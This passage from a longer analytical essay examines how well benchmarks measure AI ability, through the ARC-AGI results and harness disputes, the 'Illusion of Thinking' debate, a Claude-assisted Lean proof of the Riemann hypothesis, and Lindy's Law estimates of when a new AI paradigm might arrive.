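Burnham sees Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, which they would hardly need if one ability improved everything. But early language models beat many specialised systems after training on ordinary web text, which suggests that some abilities transfer. The most likely explanation is a mixture of transfer and specialised training.

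Burnham suggests finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether its scores follow the common factor. Outsiders would struggle to find one because they don't know what the models were trained on. The result matters because in a contingent world, the ECI could rise steadily for years while models remained weak at whatever no developer had paid to improve.

### Scores that are too low

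Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. A model that solves a hard problem it had not seen before clearly has some way of solving it, but a failure may be due to the wording of the question, the required answer format, a limit on output length, a missing tool or an error in the answer key. Errors in benchmarks are fairly common. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

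Desai and colleagues found a formatting problem when they checked their rankings against those from HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where models wrote a short answer and a program looked for an exact match. The correlation was probably lower on those four because HELM's prompts included worked examples, which showed the models how to lay out their answers. These correlations are rough because the two projects had only three models in common, but Desai and colleagues thought the problem serious enough to drop the four benchmarks.

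The best-known dispute about low scores began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, and on the hardest both failed completely. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit.

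Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that the models had lost marks on some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because a boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs of people across under the study's rules. He also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions could not fit within the models' output limit. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves, several models could write one for 15 discs. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

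A Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The next table assumes that the solver uses ten tokens per move and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | about 1,300 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 | practically zero |

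The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few to list every move for 15 discs but enough for 10, where they were already failing. Occasional slips would account for some of those failures. A solver with a very small, constant chance of error on each move would seem to collapse suddenly as the puzzles got longer, even if it reasoned the same way throughout. But slips do not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, or why they failed at about the same point when the researchers gave them the algorithm.

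In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles from Apple's study. When they used only river crossings that had solutions, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still struggled at around eight discs, even when they could solve it in stages. Apple's researchers had therefore found a real weakness of early 2025 models in carrying out a long procedure without code, but their river-crossing results were an artefact of including unsolvable puzzles. The models could often write a program for the procedure they could not carry out, so the verdict depends on whether the test allows one. A similar disagreement about harnesses affects how people interpret ARC-AGI scores.

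### Two proposals for reform

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) attribute much of the trouble to trying to measure intelligence at all. They distinguish three assumptions behind current tests: that a good system should do well on many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that intelligence is a real property that explains the scores (realism). They would keep only the first and define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. In support, they note that users of LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, do not necessarily prefer models with higher ARC-AGI scores.

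Their definition avoids the dispute about whether a common factor is real, but somebody still has to choose the distribution of tasks, and that choice could determine which model is rated more general. They accept that an average is not enough, because two models with the same average may fail on very different tasks, so they propose a second measure, Γ = 1/S, where S is the spread of a model's successes over levels of difficulty.

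This measure can give a model a lower generality score for solving harder tasks. If a model solves every task up to difficulty *a* and nothing harder, the formula gives S² = *a*³/12. A model that succeeds up to difficulty 4 therefore gets one eighth of the generality score of a model that succeeds only up to difficulty 1. The measure rewards a clean cut-off between success and failure, wherever it falls, so on its own it is a poor guide to breadth.

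In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) calls for tests that can detect the mechanism behind a success. He argues that benchmarks measure abilities badly and also change how people understand them. Researchers build systems that score well, people come to see the ability as whatever the benchmark tests, and evidence that something is missing becomes harder to notice.

As a remedy, Kalaitzidis proposes an audit. The auditor states the ability a developer claims, identifies the theory of that ability behind the claim, works out what the theory requires of a system, and asks whether a system without those features could still pass the test. Kalaitzidis applies the audit to a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously. They suggested comparing machines with people on the number of trials needed to learn a new task, and with children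 on the hours of exposure needed to learn a language. He objects that a system with fixed weights and enough relevant training could match people on both measures without the continuous feedback from its surroundings that some of the theories they cite require.

He also says people should reject his method if the tests it produces fail to separate systems that have the claimed mechanism from systems that only imitate its results, or if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in truly new conditions at least as well. This is a fair test, but he leaves it to later empirical work. Running it would require systems whose mechanisms researchers already know, because otherwise the two sides would disagree about which systems had the mechanism. Small networks trained for the purpose would be a reasonable place to start.

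### Better evidence

The easiest improvement is to alter the test and report scores on both versions. Researchers can change the names and numbers, reword the question, add irrelevant facts or, as Niven and Kao did, reverse the correct answer. Bean and colleagues recommend asking the same question in several phrasings, which human exams rarely do because people are less sensitive to wording. A large drop in score suggests memorised answers or shortcuts, but a small drop is weaker evidence against them, since developers can also train on altered questions.

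Fresh tasks protect better against contamination. Test-makers can keep some questions private, generate new ones by program, or use problems that did not exist when the model was trained. Bean and colleagues also suggest putting a "canary string" in public test files, a unique piece of text that makes it easier to check whether the file is in training data. But answering a fresh question of a familiar type shows only that the model can handle that type. Evidence of generality requires unfamiliar types of task, and it is much harder to invent these and to verify that they are unfamiliar.

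A learning curve plots performance against the amount of practice, so it can measure learning efficiency, the basis of Chollet's definition. The task must be new to every system compared. Kalaitzidis adds a useful control that interferes with the feedback. If a system improves just as much when it receives false or delayed results, it was not learning from the feedback.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon memorised those and failed on the rest, much as a look-up table would. After far more training, it got almost all the unseen pairs right. The researchers found that it now represented numbers as positions on a circle and added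 them by rotation, and that removing this part of the calculation ruined its answers.

Researchers could also see the new procedure forming inside the network while its score on unseen pairs was still poor, so they could detect the ability earlier by examining the network than by testing it. That network had one layer and a single task. Tracing every procedure in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be far harder, so for large models this kind of evidence mostly concerns particular abilities.

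## What happened when AI passed tests meant to show general intelligence?

In 2026 AI systems did two things that people had named beforehand as signs of general intelligence. They reached nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI, a series of tests based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, and one of them worked with a mathematician to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Meeting a target set in advance is better evidence than an impressive result noticed afterwards, because nobody can choose the target to suit what the systems turn out to be good at. Both results could still have explanations other than general intelligence.

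### The ARC puzzles

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the input into the output in each pair. The solver then gets one more input and has to draw the whole output. In an invented example, every input has a blue line that stops short of a red square, and in every output the line reaches the square and turns green. Most people would see the rule at once and could complete the next grid.

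Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one does not give the answer to another. The rules draw only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so language and schooling give no advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, also holds some puzzles back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a public set of 400 puzzles and a semi-private set of 100, which the foundation uses to detect systems that do well only on material they trained on.

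These precautions work against memorised answers, but the puzzles are less novel than they look. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. He trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on both sets, with the evaluation answers hidden. It solved 44% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of version 2's. The network can only do ARC puzzles, so a moderate score doesn't prove generality.

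| Version | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 2019 | Grid puzzles | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| 2, from 2025 | Harder grid puzzles | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry, 2026) |
| 3, from March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Language models made almost no progress on version 1 of ARC-AGI for four years. Then o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute. Chollet called this "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, as the rules allowed, so the format was not new to it.

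Version 2 kept the format but made the puzzles more complex. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private set. Contest entries run on limited hardware with no internet connection, which rules out the largest models. The winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, so much of their skill came from extensive training, as Chollet had warned could happen. The most successful new technique was the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, tests it and revises it.

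A year later four teams passed 85%, the score the foundation had set in 2024 as the condition for its Grand Prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the December 4 results. The score came from the hidden part of the test (EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026), so Chen's system could not have stored the answers.

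*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open general-purpose language model, inside OpenAI's Codex harness. Several agents each wrote a program to turn the example inputs into the example outputs and ran it to see whether it worked. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

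Very different designs have also made some progress. Case and Danger's program, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combining it with the previous year's best neural system gave 31.53%. We can therefore infer little about a system's architecture from its score on these puzzles.

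### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the benchmark's puzzles with small video games. At each step, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player which shapes are objects, what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to work these out by experimenting and then plan. Most of the games used for scoring are hidden, which ARC Prize says prevents systems from memorising them.

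The ARC-AGI-3 score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline, so a player who finishes everything but takes more actions than the baseline scores lower. This is why OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) could estimate the average human tester's score at only 48%, although people have solved every game.

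GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in early results. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by the two models. In July GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, reached 7.8%. OpenAI found the low score puzzling because Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*.

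OpenAI's researchers traced much of the trouble to the foundation's harness, which limited the model's memory in two ways:

- After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move.
- Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A 64 × 64 grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell Sol could see only about the last 40 screens.

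OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and using compaction instead of dropping old messages. With the same weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The foundation had chosen a plain harness to make weaknesses easy to see and comparisons between companies fair. Chollet replied that general-purpose settings are acceptable if nobody developed them for this test and every customer can use them. He told The Decoder that differing settings create "a potential parity issue", but he could accept this as long as companies report the settings and the cost.

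Chollet's rule excludes another kind of harness. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, which has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With the same weights that had scored 13.33%, Sol reached 95.35% on the public games, and a mixture of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 98.98%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers took any game that scored below 80, reran it with a stronger setting or model, and kept the better result.

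OpenAI's settings let Sol keep what it had already worked out, much as human players keep their train of thought from one move to the next. But Schema supplied a method of investigation that people had designed with these games in mind. In Chollet's formula, that method would count as one of the system's priors and so lower the credit the system gets for learning.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

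OpenAI publicised the higher figure. Constantin (2026) attributed it to the harness, the software surrounding the model, in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*, posted by kibae, complained that OpenAI's chart compared Astra's score in the new harness with Sol's 7.8% in the old one. A fairer comparison would use OpenAI's own estimate that Sol would get about 30% in the new harness.

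| | Standard harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the harness adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Changing the model adds about 55 points in the standard harness and 70 in the other harness, so the model matters more in this comparison. Constantin's title is therefore right only about the last 37 points.

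The foundation's results at different levels of reasoning effort help explain the gap. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum. Extra reasoning apparently helped Astra reconstruct what the standard harness had discarded, and added little when the adapter preserved everything.

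The same pattern appeared in December. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first in the standard harness with 81.2%. The choice between Astra and Fable therefore depends on whether someone wants the best available agent or the model that performs better with only its own notes.

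According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking what was happening. It did this without Schema's instructions, and because the games were hidden, it did not have the answers in advance. In July people had to build that method into the harness, and by September a model was using it unprompted. This is the best evidence in the ARC record that the models themselves improved.

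The result does not show where the improvement came from, since OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games. Chollet had expected a leading model to master version 3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it, but this took six months. Outsiders cannot tell whether it happened sooner because of general ability or because developers deliberately targeted the test.

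The contest gives some evidence of how much special training is needed. Frieder's entry for version 3 learned each game only through its prompt and its own files, where it recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. No one trained its weights on the test games, although one submission switched partway through to weights trained with reinforcement learning. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running on one graphics card for nine hours. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* requires 100% for the $700,000 main prize, which remains unclaimed.

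All of this learning happened within a context window and a set of notes. It is evidence against the view that a model with fixed weights cannot learn an unfamiliar system of rules. Byrnes made a narrower claim. He doubted that such a model could keep building new concepts on top of new concepts for years, which a game with a handful of levels hardly tests.

### Is Astra AGI?

OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists demonstrations ranging from formatting a legal contract to laying out a circuit board, but cautions that it was not yet clear how well Astra would do such work without critical errors.

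The ARC scores cannot establish the claim under OpenAI's own charter, which reserves the term AGI for systems that work with great autonomy and do better than people at most jobs of economic value. In its October report on the two scores, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Winning small games efficiently is not itself economically valuable work, so the scores would support the claim only with evidence that the ability carries over to such work.

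ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says its tests are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard. On this account, a perfect score means AI has closed one gap, and the next version of the test is designed to find another. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test for what it calls the invention gap, which concerns the ability to create new ideas and not only apply known ones.

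A critic could fairly say that a series of tests like this never has to end, although Chollet gave a stopping rule in 2024. He wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4 will be consistent with this rule if ordinary people can do its tasks. If the tasks require invention that few people ever manage, the standard will have moved from the breadth of ordinary human ability to exceptional talent.

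### Marcus's claim of vindication

Gary Marcus took Astra's success as support for his long-held view that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling is not enough. Marcus said in December 2025 that language models lack world models and would probably never deliver what their developers had promised (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

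He accepted that Astra seemed to be a real advance. In remarks gleem quoted in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work.

Marcus holds that success on such tasks requires explicit models made of symbols and rules. The foundation's description of Astra supports this, as does the success of Schema. He also holds that more training of neural networks would not be enough, so engineers would have to add symbolic machinery. Astra's shorthand counts against this second claim, because the foundation says the model developed it without being given it.

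Sutton could claim the result too, because nobody crafted Astra's rules by hand. He told *Nature* that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably call Astra a classical system running on a network. To test whether the written rules guide Astra's play, someone could alter one mid-game and see whether its next moves follow the altered rule.

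### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros, the inputs that make it equal zero, determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Riemann suspected that, apart from a well-understood set, the zeros all lie on a single line. If so, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*. For *x* = 10 billion, the formula gives 455,055,615 and the true count is 455,052,511. The error is 3,104, while √*x* is 100,000.

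On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a family of related functions. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it, all of which accepted it, and announced the result the next day. After such a check, people need only confirm that the final theorem is the one they meant and that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

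*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude had divided the work. He started from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who gave a new proof of a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at one point. If a polynomial of degree *d* vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. Making *m* large gives a tight limit on the number of points.

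Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to multiplicity, which means vanishing several times at a point. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a realistic setting that resembled it. Claude then proposed replacing multiplicity with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. It astonished Alpöge by suggesting a chain of length √*X* for a sum over primes up to *X*. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on October 6 with a related result from OpenAI and ends on November 16.

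Claude could not have memorised this proof, because its ingredients were in the mathematical literature but no one had combined them this way before. The checker could reject bad proposals but not make good ones, and Claude could not have succeeded by trying proofs at random until the checker accepted one. If each line of a proof could continue in only ten ways, a 100-line proof would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, more than any computer could go through.

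The proof also tests Byrnes's view that language models break down when new ideas rest on other new ideas, none of them in the weights. Its 17 million lines contain long chains of results that no training text included, each relying on the ones before. This is a better test of depth than an ARC game, and Claude did well on it. Claude had help from Alpöge, who chose the direction at the start, and from Lean, which verified each result before others depended on it. Byrnes's prediction might still hold in a subject where early mistakes go unnoticed.

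### How people read the proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, saw the proof as a warning. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that its methods should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including building AI. He compared the news to a company announcing a large stock of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but could be enriched further by the same process.

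Yudkowsky also argued that the Riemann hypothesis mattered more than other problems because people had named it beforehand. OpenAI had released more than 700 mathematical results on October 6, and a sceptic could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis could not have been selected in this way. This is a good argument against selection bias, but it does not show that the problem was a good sign of general ability.

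Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but compared it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an impressive use of brute force that did not carry over to much else. He gave three reasons for doubting that it would generalise:

- An exceptional mathematician had guided the work. If AGI had arrived, Marcus argued, the human would have been unnecessary.
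- The work relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of checked mathematics that many people had written over several years. Medicine and business have nothing like it.
- Mathematical proofs allow formal verification, which is hard to achieve elsewhere.

The first reason limits how much credit Claude should get, but mathematicians often collaborate, and needing a good collaborator does not show that someone lacks general intelligence. The second is partly about the harness, like the dispute over ARC-AGI. Lean also does less of the problem-solving than Marcus's description suggests. In a proof like this, it mainly checks steps that have to come from elsewhere.

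The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's argument. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software, answers medical questions and plays ARC games. Marcus could fairly reply that one product may contain many separately trained skills, which is Burnham's "contingent" world, but that objection concerns how the model became broad, not whether it is broad.

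His point about verification is much stronger. If Claude made only one mistake in every 100,000 lines, a proof of 17 million lines would contain about 170 mistakes, and any of them could ruin it. A checker would let Claude find each one and try again. Even an extremely reliable system would need a checker to be confident that a proof this long was right.

There is also some doubt about what the proof adds to mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that he had heard of no new techniques, but Alpöge described several. Kai Williams judged the proof too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, also has a draft proof of more than 900 pages, which he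 says is far from ready. If his proof succeeds, the problem may have been closer to human reach than people thought.

In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Olle Häggström (2026) reports an exchange about that possibility. One commentator suggested that the problem had been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, granted this but replied that better methods for building AI might then also be easier to find than expected.

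### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

The mathematical results are easier to interpret alongside the tasks where AI still does badly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 10, 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if a quick and reliable procedure can check whether an answer is right. People have to judge the results of open-ended work, such as planning a wedding or writing a useful report, and they may disagree.

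A reliable check supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning during training, and it can turn rare successes into dependable ones when the model is in use. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a checker gives it about a 95% chance of finding a correct answer in 3,000 attempts. Without a checker, about three of the 3,000 answers would be right, but there would be no way to tell which.

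The ARC tests are also verifiable. In versions 1 and 2, a system can run a candidate rule on the example pairs and see whether it reproduces them. In version 3, it can predict the next screen and compare the prediction with what appears. Schema and Frieder's agents both depend on such checks. Faisal reports that the foundation's organisers credit the Riemann proof to the same abilities that version 3 tests, namely finding goals, planning, memory and exploration.

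The two successes cover very different subjects, children's-game graphics and some of the hardest mathematics, but they are less independent than they look. In both, the system can easily propose, test and revise as many times as needed, so neither shows how it would perform when it can't.

Evidence from ordinary work suggests that it matters. In the same month as the proof, none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, and the best agent on the freelance projects still failed most of them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to almost 100% in six months. These results are consistent with a large gap between the two kinds of task. They are weaker evidence that the gap is growing, because points on different tests are not equivalent and the freelance scores are also rising quickly.

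Verifiability is also a matter of degree. Lean can check a line of proof almost instantly. A biologist can test whether a drug works, but the trial may take years and give an uncertain answer. A new method for training AI falls in between, because researchers can measure the loss in a small experiment within hours but may need an expensive run to learn whether the advantage lasts. More compute can make up for an unreliable check or a slow simulation, up to a point, but it cannot shorten a ten-year trial or determine what counts as a good essay.

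Yudkowsky agrees with Kapoor and his colleagues more than their tone suggests, since both sides expect AI to do best where results can be tested. They disagree about how much of what matters can be tested, and whether skill gained on testable work will carry over to the rest. Kai Williams raised the possibility that it won't, writing that models might solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

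### What the critics had said beforehand

Marcus made one prediction in 2024 that turned out well, which was that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. Two of his other claims look wrong. In Marcus (2024), *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, he expected generative AI to "soon flame out", and by Häggström's account he accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis.

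Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* lists what Marcus thought AGI would still need, including better world models and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data, which he thought would take at least a decade. Turning a grid of coloured cells into logical rules is a small example of deriving such representations. Marcus could say that games of this size are too simple to count, but he had not specified a size. He gave his clearest test after GPT-5 came out in 2025, when he wrote that he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without users finding large numbers of ridiculous errors. Neither ARC-AGI nor a proof bears on that test, so he can remain unconvinced without contradicting himself.

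The foundation was more careful, promising only prizes for reaching the 85% and 100% thresholds it had set in advance. When the best contest score on version 2 was 24%, ARC Prize (2025) said that AGI would still need new ideas, but it did not say which result would show that someone had found them.

Yudkowsky's statement that people had long named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign has some support. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in 2024 that an AI able to prove it was "not one I'd want to meet". Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander as another example, but when he checked, he found that Alexander had used P versus NP instead. Sutherland also seems to have assumed that the machine would find the proof by itself, whereas the system that helped to find it needed direction from a specialist.

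Almost nobody foresaw the timing. Only days before the proof, forecasters on Metaculus expected a solution in 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. Errors this large are a reason to distrust both confident statements about what current methods cannot do, including in open-ended work, and intuitions about which abilities come together. Many people had assumed that a machine capable of this proof would already be better than people at nearly everything else. The proof fits the gap that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan had described in work published ten days earlier. Rapid improvement on work that only people can judge, by a model trained mainly on tasks with a reliable check, would count against their view.

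## What changes for forecasts and safety research if the difference is one of kind?

Some people who think language models lack something essential conclude that AGI must be far off. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* called this "a big sigh of relief". The commenter reasoned that neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, so anyone who doubts that LLMs will scale to AGI has no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years.

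In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answers "Probably so". Needing a new paradigm doesn't imply a long wait for one. If the gap between LLMs and AGI is a difference in kind, more compute won't close it, but somebody could still find a method next year that would.

### Alexander's estimate

The blogger Scott Alexander made this reply in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, and asks how different the replacement would have to be:

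1. The history of AI is like a family tree. Neural networks appeared in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024.
2. AGI will probably branch off somewhere on this tree. The brain is itself a neural network, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce its learning on a computer.
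3. Sceptics such as LeCun and Marcus usually think the field went wrong with the transformer. They are therefore waiting for an advance about as large as the transformer, or perhaps as large as deep learning.
4. The transformer is nine years old and deep learning is sixteen. By a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, the median wait for another advance of the same size is nine or sixteen years.
5. The same rule gives a 25% chance that the wait is less than three years, or five for an advance as large as deep learning.

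People who expect LLMs to be enough also think AGI will take roughly three to five years. Alexander concludes that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, that doesn't justify treating the risk as a problem for some vague future date.

Lindy's Law predicts that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The present is probably an ordinary moment in the gap between two advances, so there is a 25% chance that it falls in the last quarter of the gap. In that case, if nine years have passed since the last advance, at most three remain before the next. In general, if *T* years have passed, the chance that the next advance arrives within *t* years is *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

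The table applies the formula to the main branches of Alexander's tree, as of 2026.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer networks | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

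Alexander's arithmetic is right, but the last column also gives the sceptics some support. Under the rule, there is a one in four chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years.

The forecast depends most on the choice of row. Alexander himself says Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something from outside it. If that means going back to the multi-layer networks of 1967, the 25th percentile is twenty years, so a sceptic can accept the method and still think AGI is probably far off.

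Alexander explains in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) that Lindy's Law is also a rule for people who know nothing else about the process. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the effect arises even when the chance of an event is the same every year, provided nobody knows that chance. For example, suppose every possible rate of discovery is equally likely at first. Nine years without a discovery make the high rates less plausible, and averaging over all the rates, weighted by their updated plausibility, gives the formula above.

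The 25% estimate uses only the time since the latest discovery. If we count deep learning and the transformer as two discoveries in the 59 years since 1967, the same method gives a chance of 1 − (59/62)³, or about 14%, that another arrives within three years.

The growth of the field could shorten the wait. If the number of researchers doubles every three years, and the next advance depends on total effort rather than time, the median wait for another advance like the transformer falls from nine years to less than three. Alexander accepts that later discoveries may be harder, but says that growing numbers of researchers usually make up for this. Because AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI will increasingly help with it, he treats the Lindy's Law estimate as an upper bound on the wait.

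His estimate also skips a step, because an advance as large as the transformer may not be the one that AGI needs. If only half of such advances would lead to AGI, his 25% chance of one within three years becomes about a one in eight chance of the advance AGI needs, which is still too high to justify relief.

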